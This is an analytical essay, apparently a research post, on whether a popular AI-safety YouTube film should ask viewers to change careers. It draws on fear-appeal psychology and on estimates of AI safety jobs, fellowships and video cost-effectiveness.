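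The pilot results were also weak, as Witte acknowledges. She gave a leaflet about AIDS and condoms to 40 students in one study and 146 in the other. In both studies, students with positive scores had better attitudes to condoms, but their intentions to use them were not reliably different. In the larger study, the two groups' intentions averaged 5.68 and 5.64. Reported condom use six weeks later did not differ reliably either. Students with positive scores in the larger study were, if anything, slightly more inclined to call the leaflet exaggerated, the opposite of what she had predicted.

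Despite its faults, the rule raises a practical difficulty for anyone showing one film to ten million viewers. Witte advises communicators to keep reminding people in danger control of the threat, but to talk only about solutions to people in fear control, who are already frightened enough. The engineer and the care worker therefore need different messages, but both see the same film.

### What else could happen to people who cannot switch

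The care worker's score of 1 for self-efficacy was about a career in AI safety, and he probably knew before he watched the film that he couldn't have one, so the reminder does him little harm. But he has heard only one request, a demanding one, and may conclude that helping means working in the field and therefore that he cannot help at all. That would be more harmful, because Witte's model would then predict fear control even when somebody later asks him for something easy.

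The same request may also raise his response efficacy. Before the film he may have thought that nothing could be done, and rated response efficacy at 2. With self-efficacy at 1 and threat at 10, his score would have been −7. Hearing that useful work exists raises it to −3. By Witte's arithmetic, an appeal he cannot follow still leaves him better off than a warning with no request, though his score is still too low for him to act. In the other version of her theory, both kinds of efficacy must be high, so he has gained nothing.

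He may also feel better because other people are dealing with the problem, a reason the model doesn't include. Bandura's *Social cognitive theory* distinguishes acting directly from "proxy agency", which is relying on intermediaries to act. Proxy agency is usually sensible, and most people who cross a bridge rely on someone else to have engineered it. A career appeal seems likely to encourage it, because the appeal describes safety work as a profession with its own training and job board. The care worker could delegate actively, by donating or by voting for a politician who takes AI safety seriously. Or he could assume that the experts are handling it, in which case safety advocates lose a supporter they may need if governments have to restrain AI companies.

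People may be more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one. The social psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues named this the door-in-the-face effect in 1975. They attributed it to reciprocity, in which the asker seems to have made a concession and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. An alternative explanation is contrast, since sending a 60-second message looks trivial beside changing careers.

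If reciprocity explains the effect, the person must refuse a large request and then see the requester retreat to a smaller one, preferably in one conversation. A viewer who skims a list of links has not refused anyone, and Floyd has not backed down from a request. Cialdini's team found that most of the effect disappeared when they described both favours together and let people choose, which is close to what a menu does. An adviser on the telephone could produce the effect more easily than a film could. If contrast explains the effect, the viewer only needs to notice both requests, and the order of the links would matter.

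Campbell and Kay (2014) argue in *Solution Aversion* that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. In their best-known case, American conservatives were more willing to accept climate science when the proposed remedy was a free-market one than when it was regulation. Witte's model assumes that a viewer judges the threat before the remedy, but in solution aversion the viewer's judgement of the remedy changes their judgement of the threat.

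People can easily dislike a request to give up their career. The care worker might conclude, without quite noticing, that the danger probably isn't real, because if it were he would have to do something drastic. Other remedies would put off other people. Someone who distrusts AI companies may dislike the idea of working for one, and someone enthusiastic about new technology may dislike the open letter's call for a ban. Offering several remedies makes each viewer more likely to find one they can accept, but also more likely to find one they strongly dislike.

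### A danger that no individual can remove

Most of the research behind Witte's model concerns actions that protect the person who takes them, such as putting on sunscreen. Neither the care worker nor the engineer has a similar option. Even if one of them becomes an excellent safety researcher, their own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe hardly changes.

This makes response efficacy ambiguous. The care worker might reasonably rate the 60-second message at 1 if a researcher asks whether his own message would reduce the danger, and at 5 if she asks whether messages from a million voters would. His rating of 3 in the example could be a muddled compromise between the two. If he rated it 5 instead, his score for the message would rise from 0 to +2, the same as the engineer's score for changing careers.

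*Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy* (Bandura, 2000) treats collective efficacy as a key part of people's capacity to act together. For a danger like this one, it may matter more than self-efficacy. Almost everybody can send a message, so self-efficacy for sending one hardly varies and cannot explain why some people send it and others don't. They are more likely to differ in whether they think voters will get what they demand.

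Ferrara and colleagues summarise a study in Namibia in which Witte and two colleagues tried adding collective efficacy to her model. They interviewed 400 people who lived near a mission hospital about taking in children orphaned by AIDS. Among people who did not feel personally threatened by HIV, those who thought that their community both stigmatised it and could mobilise resources were more likely to expect that they and their neighbours would adopt orphans. Confidence in their own ability to resist social pressure did not predict willingness to help. The respondents reported only what they expected to do, and villagers who can see the orphans around them are very different from the scattered audience of a YouTube film. Still, adopting orphans, which protects nobody from infection, is closer to political work on AI than using a condom is.

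Because the original model focuses on individuals, it treats politics oddly. Witte lists angry protest by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a fear control reaction, alongside denial. But a resident who cannot afford to move may have no better way to reduce the danger than to protest until somebody makes the reactor safer. By the same classification, a viewer who joins an angry march against AI companies would be avoiding the problem, although grassroots groups would say he was doing what they had asked.

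Political scientists have a different account of frightening speech, in which the audience only has to consent. In securitisation theory, as Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner outline it in *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a leader presents something as an existential threat, and if the public accepts the claim, emergency measures become legitimate. If Wiblin is right about what voters could make a government do, the care worker would need very little self-efficacy to be useful, and asking for his consent would suit him better than asking him to change careers.

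Collective efficacy can also discourage people from acting. Someone who is sure that a million other voters will write to their representatives has little reason to write too. Belief in the group should therefore lead to action mainly when people also think the group needs more people like them, or when they would be ashamed to leave the work to others.

### Criticisms of the model and some replies

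Witte stated her 1992 model as twelve propositions, and twenty years later none had unequivocal support. The lack of support is most damaging for her central claim, that fear and efficacy interact, so that fear helps with people who feel able to act and backfires with people who don't. Shen and Dillard find no evidence of this interaction in the meta-analyses, which tend to show that threat and efficacy have separate, additive effects. Ferrara and colleagues, including Witte herself, accept that this additive pattern fits the combined studies better than her model does.

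In Witte's model, frightening the care worker and then asking him to do something impossible makes him turn away. In the additive version, fear makes him somewhat more likely to act whatever he thinks of his abilities, and low self-efficacy only means he does less than the engineer. If the additive version is right, a career appeal he couldn't follow would be wasted on him but wouldn't harm him.

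Ferrara and colleagues offer a partial defence. They point out that earlier theorists counted everyone who failed to act as unaffected, when some of these people were suppressing their fear. An average over both groups could hide the damage. The defence is plausible, and it makes measurement essential, since a bored viewer and a terrified one may both close the tab.

Defensive reactions are hard to measure. Witte admits that people who are avoiding a thought may not know it, and she used a memory test to check their answers. Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018) question whether these reactions are one phenomenon or several. If a researcher can count an angry comment, a joke and a shrug as fear control after seeing them, no result could refute the model. Its defenders can avoid this by specifying in advance which reactions they expect and from whom. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021) tested some of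 the model's predictions over time in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*. They surveyed 164 students twice about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results matched all their hypotheses about danger control. But danger control is the less disputed half of the model, and these students could do what health officials were asking.

Shen and Dillard also object that most researchers compare different people at a single moment, whereas Witte's account, like the old drive theory, is about fear that rises and then falls within one person. Such comparisons can show whether more frightened people are more persuaded, but not whether relief persuades them. When Shen and Dillard reanalysed data on a message about flu vaccination, the rise and fall of a person's fear did predict persuasion. The pattern was different in people afraid of needles, for whom the remedy was also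 frightening, as giving up a secure job would be for a man with two children.

The model also omits the cost of acting. Protection motivation theory includes it, and Balla and Hagger report that people who see higher costs have weaker intentions. *An extension of the extended parallel process model*, an experiment on exercise and heart health, proposes adding barriers to Witte's list. Self-efficacy may cover some of these barriers, because Ferrara and colleagues define it to include having the necessary resources, such as time or money. That accounts for the care worker, who cannot switch, but it works less well for an engineer who could easily switch but would lose half her salary. Her self-efficacy is high whatever the pay cut, so Witte's score for her stays the same even though her reluctance is rational.

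Finally, the model may apply poorly to people who are already frightened before the message begins. Ferrara and colleagues describe an experiment with 434 Namibian students, most of whom were already terrified of AIDS. Frightening leaflets did not frighten them further, and leaflets about how well condoms work also had little effect. Someone who watches the *AI 2027* film after a week of reading about extinction may react the same way, and the choice of closing request would then make little difference.

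### What each prediction implies

Researchers could test most of these ideas by showing randomly assigned groups the film with different endings: no request, a career appeal, a small request or a menu of options. They would need to record who is able to change careers before the film, and what people believe and do afterwards.

| Prediction | What researchers should find among people who cannot switch |
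|---|---|
| The request lowers self-efficacy | After a career appeal they feel less able to help in any way than after no request, and a menu prevents this |
| The request raises response efficacy | After a career appeal they think the danger more preventable than after no request |
| They delegate to experts | They still think the danger serious, but feel calmer and do fewer small things themselves |
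| Door-in-the-face | Those who have just refused a career change agree to a small request more often than people who heard only the small one |
| Solution aversion | Belief in the danger falls most among those who most dislike the remedy |
| Fear control | Avoidance, denial or resentment of the speaker is greatest among those who feel most threatened and least able to act |
| Collective efficacy matters most | Confidence in a group they belong to predicts letters and volunteering better than self-efficacy does |

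Several of these reactions would be hard to tell apart in a careless study. A viewer who has left the matter to experts and a viewer who thinks the danger is nonsense will both report feeling calm, so researchers must ask separately how serious the danger is and who is dealing with it. Solution aversion and fear control both involve disbelief, but researchers can distinguish them by studying people who could switch careers but would hate to. An engineer who knows she could switch but loves her present job doesn't lack self-efficacy, so if a career appeal makes her doubt the danger, solution aversion is the better explanation.

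Testing the additive version of the theory requires a separate comparison, in which researchers vary how frightening the film is and keep the request the same. If Witte is right, a scarier film should lead people like the engineer to do more and people like the care worker to do less. If the additive version is right, both groups should do more.

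## How many people can make the switch

Witte's model and the additive version differ on what a career appeal does to people who can't follow it. The difference matters because most viewers can't. AI safety employers hire between a few hundred and a few thousand people a year, while the film of *AI 2027* alone has ten million views. Even if its viewers took every job in the field for the next three years, more than 99% of them would probably still work elsewhere.

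Nobody keeps a register of the field, so a closer estimate has to combine staff counts, job advertisements and admission figures from training programmes, each of which is incomplete.

### Staff and vacancies

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time staff, of whom 600 do technical research and 500 do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The analyst searched for relevant organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. The analyst's earlier count was about 400 in 2022, so the field has grown by about 230 people a year. Employers also replace staff who leave. If one in ten leaves each year, which is only an assumption, employers hire about 340 people a year in total.

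Some readers thought the count was too low. One, who works on technical safety at a university, said that many people do such research outside organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. Another reader, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said the analyst had overcounted by including 25 staff there, since perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the most advanced AI. The analyst accepted both points. BlueDot Impact, like 80,000 Hours, says that a few thousand people work on the problem.

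Job advertisements also suggest a larger field. Weronika (2026), a fellow on the Astra training programme, analysed the 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026. These came from 540 organisations, whereas the staff count covers fewer than 115. They average about 1,200 a year, which a field of 1,100 people could not advertise unless it replaced everyone annually. Either the field is larger than that, or many of the advertisements are for work that the staff count left out.

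The number of advertisements is still rising. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. The three-year total implies about 120 a month since January 2025, if Weronika sorted the jobs in the same way. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours' list of organisations showed about 280 openings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accounted for 95 of these, counting only their safety, policy and security roles. The list gave no figure for many employers, so the real total was higher.

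Far fewer of these jobs suit the hospital administrator in Leeds. In Weronika's data, 43% of advertisements list research skills, 24% policy and 21% software engineering. Between 15% and 19% list operations, depending on the correction for a change in the board's labels, and 7% list outreach. The combination that best describes her, operations and management, appears in 153 advertisements over three years, or about 50 jobs a year worldwide. Many jobs never reach the board, though, and Weronika suspects that senior ones are especially likely to be missing.

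The board has also become less useful to people like her. In July 2026 the charity stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because rapid AI progress that year had made work on AI look much more valuable by comparison (80,000 Hours, *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). A hospital administrator's experience would probably have counted most in global health. The charity still lists junior jobs in these areas and links to other boards.

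### Courses and fellowships

BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni, but its courses take 25 to 40 hours each and don't come with a job, so the number of alumni doesn't show how many people the field can employ. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. If that were true of all 10,000, 2,500 people would have found such roles, more than twice the field's entire staff count. BlueDot therefore probably defines "impactful roles" broadly. The percentage also doesn't show how many graduates would have found the same work without the course.

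BlueDot Impact also turns applicants away. BlueDot's *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?* says the organisation favours people who are already applying for roles, going to events or building things. It sends anyone who has not yet thought seriously about the risks to a two-hour introductory course instead. Most people who have just seen their first film about AI would belong in that introductory course.

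Fellowships are closer to employment, since they pay people to do research or policy work for a few months under a mentor. They are also far harder to enter. Completed applications to MATS rose from 1,296 for one cohort to 2,210 for the next, in summer 2026 (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2026). MATS made about 120 offers that summer and 108 people accepted (MATS, *Stream–applicant matching*, 2026), so roughly one applicant in twenty got a place.

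Pivotal (2026) runs a nine-week research fellowship in London for people interested in research or policy careers. It admits about 3% of applicants and says similar programmes admit between 1% and 5%. Anthropic does not say how many people apply to its Fellows programme. In November, the 80,000 Hours list had 26 openings for American policy fellowships, which place early-career people at think tanks or in government.

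| Programme | What a successful applicant gets | Number of people | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | 25 to 40 hours of free study | Over 10,000 so far | Not stated |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks of paid research | 108 | About 5% |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks of research in London | About 25 | About 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months of paid research | Over 200 since early 2025 | Not stated |

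MATS says that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI safety. If the same share of the summer 2026 fellows do, about 81 of the 2,210 applicants, or fewer than 4%, will have moved into the field through that cohort. Anthropic has hired over 35% of its past fellows to work full time on AI safety and has helped others do such work elsewhere.

### One call for every 7,400 views

Someone who finishes the film and wants advice can apply to speak to an adviser at the charity. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours had four advisers and planned roughly 300 calls for the first quarter. Four such quarters would make 1,200 calls a year. When the film had 8.9 million views, that was one call for every 7,400 of them:

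8,900,000 views ÷ 1,200 calls ≈ 7,400 views per call

At ten million views the figure is about 8,300.

This doesn't measure a viewer's odds of getting a call. YouTube counts plays rather than people, so repeat viewing raises the count and group viewing lowers it. Most viewers also never apply, and the people who get calls mostly come through other routes, such as the newsletter, the podcast and the website. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 advising applications in 2024, before it had released the film. That year it recorded 6.6 million website visits and held 1,317 calls, or about 5,000 visits per call, so the imbalance existed before the charity started using film.

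The charity could hold more calls. 80,000 Hours' adviser job advertisement, *Open position*, mentions 10 to 12 conversations a week, or about 500 over a working year. Twenty advisers at that pace could offer one call for every thousand views. Hiring them would be difficult, since the charity considers staffing the main limit on the service, though it is also trying out an AI chatbot that helps people prepare for calls. But more advice would not create more jobs. It could improve applications for the same vacancies, or help people learn more quickly and kindly that they should do something else.

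### How many jobs the audience could fill

80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations to find out whether its job board gets people hired, and reported in March 2026 that it had learned of about 181 new placements. It doesn't say what period these cover or how many were in AI, and its placement figures include fellowships, contract work and volunteering as well as jobs. The charity expects its records to miss many placements. It knew of 142 for 2024 and thought the true number could be up to three times as high.

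Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 21% of the top candidates came through the board, and employers found the rest in other ways. 80,000 Hours also headhunts for employers and keeps a database of more than 16,000 candidates, but about half the people employers eventually hire for the jobs it searches on were never in the database.

Employers also told the charity that the board was sending them more low-quality candidates than in 2024. Possible causes include wider publicity and AI tools that make it easy to apply for many jobs quickly. This did not seem to bother the employers much, since their median satisfaction with the board stayed at 8 out of 10.

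For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose that the film's ten million views came from five million adults, and that those adults took every AI safety job for three years.

| Assumption about hiring | Jobs a year | Jobs in three years | Share of viewers with a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff count, with one in ten leaving each year | 340 | 1,020 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Every job advertised on the board | 1,200 | 3,600 | 1 in 1,400 |
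| Three times as many jobs as the board advertises | 3,600 | 10,800 | 1 in 460 |

The figure of five million viewers is a guess. If the real number were two million, the middle estimate would rise to about one in 560. But assuming that viewers take every job is a much larger error, and it makes the estimate too high, because viewers compete with graduates, researchers and professionals who never saw the film. If five million viewers took one job in ten, the middle estimate would fall to one in 14,000. These estimates don't measure what viewers actually did or whether reaching those few is worth the effort.

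### What stops the people who want to switch

The calculation counts every adult as a possible candidate, even though many people who would like to apply run into an obstacle well before an employer chooses between them and someone else.

Skill requirements exclude more people from research jobs than any other barrier does. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme don't require a PhD, but applicants in practice need some tangible research output, according to the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd. A care worker would therefore have to do unpaid research before he could be paid to learn how. Non-technical jobs don't require research output, but most jobs on the 80,000 Hours board are for people with one to nine years of professional experience, and few are entry-level.

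Pay is a smaller problem than outsiders may expect, at least for those who get in. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours was hiring up to two headhunters in London at £84,000 to £109,000 and didn't require recruiting experience. MATS (2026) pays its fellows $6,400 a month and covers their housing and meals. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. People who don't yet have a place can apply to BlueDot for grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave a job and move into the field. If she won one, a grant of that size could make up for an administrator's lack of savings while she still had a mortgage to pay.

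Nationality can keep even talented people from making the switch. Anthropic requires its fellows to arrange their own permission to work in Britain, the United States or Canada, which excludes a large part of the world's YouTube audience. Most of its full-time research jobs require a move to San Francisco. MATS, by contrast, accepts all nationalities, pays for an American exchange visa, and says that roughly half of its fellows are international. Of the 54 entries on the 80,000 Hours list of organisations, 14 mention visa sponsorship and 19 mention remote work open to people worldwide.

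The length and location of a fellowship may determine whether people who look after children or parents can take it. The next MATS programme runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. Free housing in Berkeley is generous for a single graduate, but a care worker with two children and a mother to look after could hardly use it. Anthropic asks for four months of full-time work, though it considers exceptions case by case. BlueDot's courses are much easier to fit around a family because people can take them part-time and online, but they don't provide an income.

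Everyone who is left faces competition. If a person had a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships and the results were independent, she would have a 26% chance of getting at least one offer (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). Her true chance is probably lower, because whatever led one programme to reject her would often lead others to do the same. Applying also takes time. The first stage at MATS takes a few hours, including a 20-minute reasoning test, and applicants who reach the coding assessment for experimental research spend another three to five hours on it.

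Rejection is weak evidence that somebody lacks ability. When MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The comparison excludes rejected applicants, so it may understate how well the process screens out unsuitable people. Reapplying also seems to help. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), mentors put 15.2% of returning applicants on their lists of people they would take, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Part of the gap probably exists because weaker candidates give up after one rejection.

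All this takes months, and people in the field think time is short. Applications for the winter MATS programme closed on 6 September 2026. Applicants hear the result in November, and those accepted start in January and finish in April, seven months after applying. About three-quarters of MATS fellows then continue for another six to twelve months with funding. A viewer who first needs a year to build skills could take two years to reach a permanent job. By then, if the shortest forecasts are right, the job she prepared for may no longer exist. People who already have the skills face much less of this risk.

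### Whether the field could make more room

The estimates so far treat the number of jobs as fixed, which the charity could fairly dispute because the field has grown quickly. MATS has moved from two fellowships a year to three, and could take about 360 people a year if each had 120 places. But applications to MATS also rose by 70% between the last two cohorts with available figures, and it still accepted only one applicant in twenty for its summer 2026 cohort, the largest it had run.

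More applicants don't automatically create more jobs, because junior staff need supervisors. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior researchers, who can each mentor only a few people well, was holding technical organisations back even when they had money. Employers therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision from the start. The summer 2026 programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so even there one more mentor makes room for about one more fellow. A film that brought in a single experienced research manager might create more openings than one that brought in fifty promising students.

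Employers' accounts support the claim that experienced people are scarce. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that employers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several of the 38 leaders said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for jobs outside technical research. The administrator might make an excellent chief of staff, and employers seldom ask for a research background when hiring for leadership jobs. Of the 349 leadership jobs that Weronika found, 52% listed management as a requirement and fewer than 9% listed research.

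But 349 leadership jobs in three years is about 116 a year. An employer can spend months looking for a chief of staff and still need only one, so a real shortage of managers may amount to a few dozen vacancies. The data on the shortage are also limited. Barnes's survey is more than a year old, and MATS spoke to fewer people in policy than in technical work.

AI is changing whom employers want to hire. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed, while juniors often accept code that later has to be rewritten. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgement about what to research and how to direct AI systems. MATS trains junior researchers, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate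 this.

Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, paying the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year (Anthropic, 2026). Its reason was that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as AI models improve. Residents need no background in machine learning. Organisations were still training newcomers, though. Anthropic was recruiting another group of fellows that autumn, and MATS was expanding. It is less certain whether those newcomers will find permanent jobs.

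Automation has been less straightforward in non-technical work, judging by headhunting at 80,000 Hours. In 2025 the charity cut the staff time needed for a candidate search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of that year it had shifted back towards searches run by people with AI assistance, because it preferred a few excellent searches to many good ones. It ran 187 searches in one quarter of 2026 and was hiring more headhunters. This is one small employer, but AI had reduced the staff time a search could take without yet removing the need for staff.

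Someone who cannot find a job might start their own project or organization. BlueDot gives grants for new projects, and MATS now has a track for founders and people who want to build up the field. A successful founder also creates jobs for others. But Coefficient Giving has had trouble finding founders to fund, which suggests that founding something is a poor first step for nearly everyone in a lay audience.

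Other people could work on the problem in the jobs they already have. An official can ask to join a team that works on AI policy, and a law lecturer can start writing about who is liable when an AI system causes a disaster. Neither needs a vacancy at an AI safety organisation or would appear in the estimates above. The university researcher who criticised the staff count was describing such people. Nobody knows how many there are, so the estimates could be much too low for officials, academics, journalists and engineers. The administrator has less work that could be redirected to the problem, and the care worker has even less. The AI systems a hospital buys, for example, raise questions about patient safety and privacy rather than human extinction.

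## What viewers did, and the case for asking many to reach a few

Few viewers could ever work in AI safety, but a film that moved even ten of them into the field might be worth its cost. Finding out whether a film did this would require following up with its viewers. 80,000 Hours has published detailed figures on how many people watched its films, but very little on what they did afterwards.

### Nearly twelve million views

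Chana Messinger, who runs the charity's video team, reviewed its first two films in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). One was the film of *AI 2027*. The other, from October 2025, was about Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that had briefly produced abusive, pro-Nazi messages and called itself MechaHitler.

| | *AI 2027* film | Grok film |
|---|---|---|
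| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | About $0.11 | About $0.40 |

Messinger dates the view counts to December 2024, but neither film existed then, so she evidently means December 2025. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours reported that the two films had more than 10 million and 3 million views.

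The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the *AI 2027* film. In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* (80,000 Hours, 2025), the post that launched the Grok film, the team guessed that its first success had been lucky and prepared for a much smaller audience. The Grok film's audience was smaller, but still far larger than the team had once hoped for. On the *AI 2027* film, 97.3% of ratings were positive. Some critical comments on both films complained of fear-mongering. Witte's model would predict roughly this response from people who resent a frightening speaker, but people who simply thought the films were wrong would also write such comments.

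Far fewer people heard the career appeal than the view count suggests. Floyd makes the appeal in the closing minutes of the *AI 2027* film, and the average view covers 29% of the film, or about ten minutes. At most about a third of views could have reached the appeal, and only if everyone who left early had done so in the opening seconds. Many people watched for a while before leaving, so the true share must be lower. Viewers could open the links under the film at any point, but they would have had to look for them.

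The viewers weren't all lay people, either. 80,000 Hours promoted the film in its newsletter, which goes to about 500,000 people, many of whom had presumably signed up for career advice. Messinger noticed that people became more likely to click on the film as YouTube began showing it to strangers, so the newsletter's subscribers don't explain its popularity, though they might account for many of any career changes that followed.

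About one view in 45 led to a subscription, but subscribing takes one click and requires no further commitment. Messinger writes that the team lacked good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards. The team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, but she writes that "we aren't sure what". When a commenter asked what the films were meant to achieve, she called measuring impact her team's biggest open question and hoped to have an answer within a quarter or two.

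80,000 Hours doesn't appear to have published a count of viewers who changed careers. The newest entry in its *Organisational reviews*, covering the second half of 2025, lists three million views for the video team's Grok film, a recommendation from the YouTuber Hank Green and two new staff, but no career changes among viewers. In a May 2026 hiring notice, Koehler (2026) adds that the Grok film had won a Webby, an award for internet media.

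The charity's web traffic is only weak evidence of what viewers did. Visits to its site fell in 2025, mainly because it had cut its advertising, so the films didn't bring in enough people to make up the difference. But they could still have prompted many visits. If one view in a hundred of the *AI 2027* film had led to a visit, the total would have been 89,000, or little more than 1% of the 6.6 million visits the site received in 2024.

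Messinger's team therefore has to guess what an hour of watching is worth. She thinks it could reasonably be valued at anywhere from a third to one three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. Film viewers are less likely than website readers to be the people 80,000 Hours is looking for and are probably paying less attention, but they are also less likely to have found the charity without the film. Across her range, the *AI 2027* film cost between about 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' 2025 review divided the charity's total costs by the hours people spent with its material and got $18 an hour for 2024. By these estimates, the film's cost per hour was anywhere from less than a fiftieth of the charity's average to nearly twice that average. The comparison makes the film look better than it should, because the $18 includes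 the cost of advising and the job board but not the hours people spend on them.

### Two thousand emails

Siliconversations, then a little-known YouTube channel, released *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You* in May 2025. The whole video was about the trick, which was to email one's political representatives using ControlAI's tool. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI safety, reports in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails when the video had at most 80,000 views. That is at least one email for every 40 views.

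Rational Animations, a larger channel, also worked with ControlAI. Its video had 1.4 million views, about 18 times as many, but people at both organisations told Trazzi that it led to far fewer emails. He doesn't give the number, but anything below 2,000 emails would be less than 0.15% of views.

Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because it was "relentless" about the emails, whereas other creators tend to discuss AI risk in general and leave a link underneath. This is plausible, and if he is right, the long list of links under the *AI 2027* film probably prompted few viewers to act. But the channels' audiences may also differ. A small channel's regular viewers may trust its host and already worry about AI, while a video that YouTube shows to a million strangers reaches many people who do neither. A fair test would show the same channel's viewers two versions of the same video.

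The 2.5% figure is also based on emails rather than people. Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that more than 30,000 people sent more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, or about five each. An American can write to two senators and a representative in one sitting, and some supporters write again months later. If Siliconversations' viewers also averaged five messages, about 400 of them wrote, which is roughly 0.5% of views. That is still a high rate for a video. ControlAI's total has since risen to more than 195,000 messages.

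Nobody has a comparable rate for career changes, and if someone did, it would certainly be lower. That wouldn't make the email the better request, because a conversion rate measures how many people comply, and people comply more readily with easier requests. An email also shows up in ControlAI's records the same day, whereas a viewer who starts reading about AI policy after a film may not change jobs for three years, and by then she may have forgotten which film it was. Neither rate measures a counterfactual effect, since some people would have found the email tool or changed careers anyway.

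The value of each act depends on what it achieves, and for emails there is at least one estimate. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British supporters directly won between 5 and 10 parliamentarians' signatures on a ControlAI statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest, since they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. At the estimated rate, the 2,000 emails from Siliconversations' viewers would win one or two signatures. A signature may not lead to a law, and a law may not make the world safer, but one or two signatures is a respectable result for a short video by one creator.

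### Scoring a film by the minute or by the deed

Donors who want to fund such videos need some way to compare them. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen proposed one for Manifund, a funding platform that has supported several video projects. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, divide the following score by what a video cost:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

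The audience score is 1 for an average person and higher for someone with more influence or at a turning point in their career. If the president of the United States were the only viewer, the score might be a billion. Fidelity measures how well a minute of a video gets an important message across, compared with a minute of a typical video by Robert Miles, one of the first people to explain AI safety on YouTube. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the donor most wants people to hear.

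By this method, good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten ordinary minutes per dollar, so the videos look cheap by comparison. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses a similar figure, 120 viewer minutes per dollar, to argue for paying twenty new creators to work full time for three months.

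The method is useful for spotting waste, but it can't settle whether to ask viewers to change careers or to take political action, because its alignment score depends on which message the donor already prefers. Abramovitch and Chen illustrate the score with a donor whose favourite message is "change your career to an AI safety career" and who values "pause AI" half as much. That donor scores a career film at 1 and a pause film at 0.5. A donor with the opposite preference would reverse the scores, and so reverse the ranking of two otherwise identical films.

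The scores are also sensitive to the data behind them. Trazzi complained that the scorers had underestimated his viewing figures by a factor of ten and overstated his costs, and said that correct data raised his score from 18 to 389. For the *AI 2027* film, the scorers used a total cost of $126,000, while Messinger put it at $160,000. The two totals include about the same direct costs and differ almost entirely in the amount counted for staff time.

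Trazzi's larger objection is that minutes are the wrong thing to count if the aim is to get people to act. He would multiply views by the number of successful requests per view, which would rank Siliconversations, a channel missing from the original ranking, first. This is an improvement because donors learn something about what viewers do. But it also rewards creators for making easy requests, since a film that led a thousand people to sign a petition would score higher than one that led a single person to spend the rest of her career on AI safety. Trazzi calls his own formula "a bit short-sighted", since a film may be only the first step in a career change that takes years.

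A better score would count different kinds of viewers separately. The founder of one training organisation, advising creators on a fellowship, divided viewers into people who could move into full-time work on AI safety and people who couldn't, but could donate, campaign or talk to others. The hospital administrator might belong to either group, and the care worker belongs to the second. A donor could then count what each group did. To add up the results, the donor would have to decide how many letters one career is worth, and the defence of the career appeal depends on that number.

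### Nine careers at $18,000 each

80,000 Hours can defend making its appeal to all its viewers, even if few of them are suited to AI safety work. A parish newsletter does the same when it asks all its readers for an organist, though most can't play. Broadcasting the appeal to everyone costs nothing extra, most people can ignore it, and one good recruit is worth a great many viewers who don't act on it.

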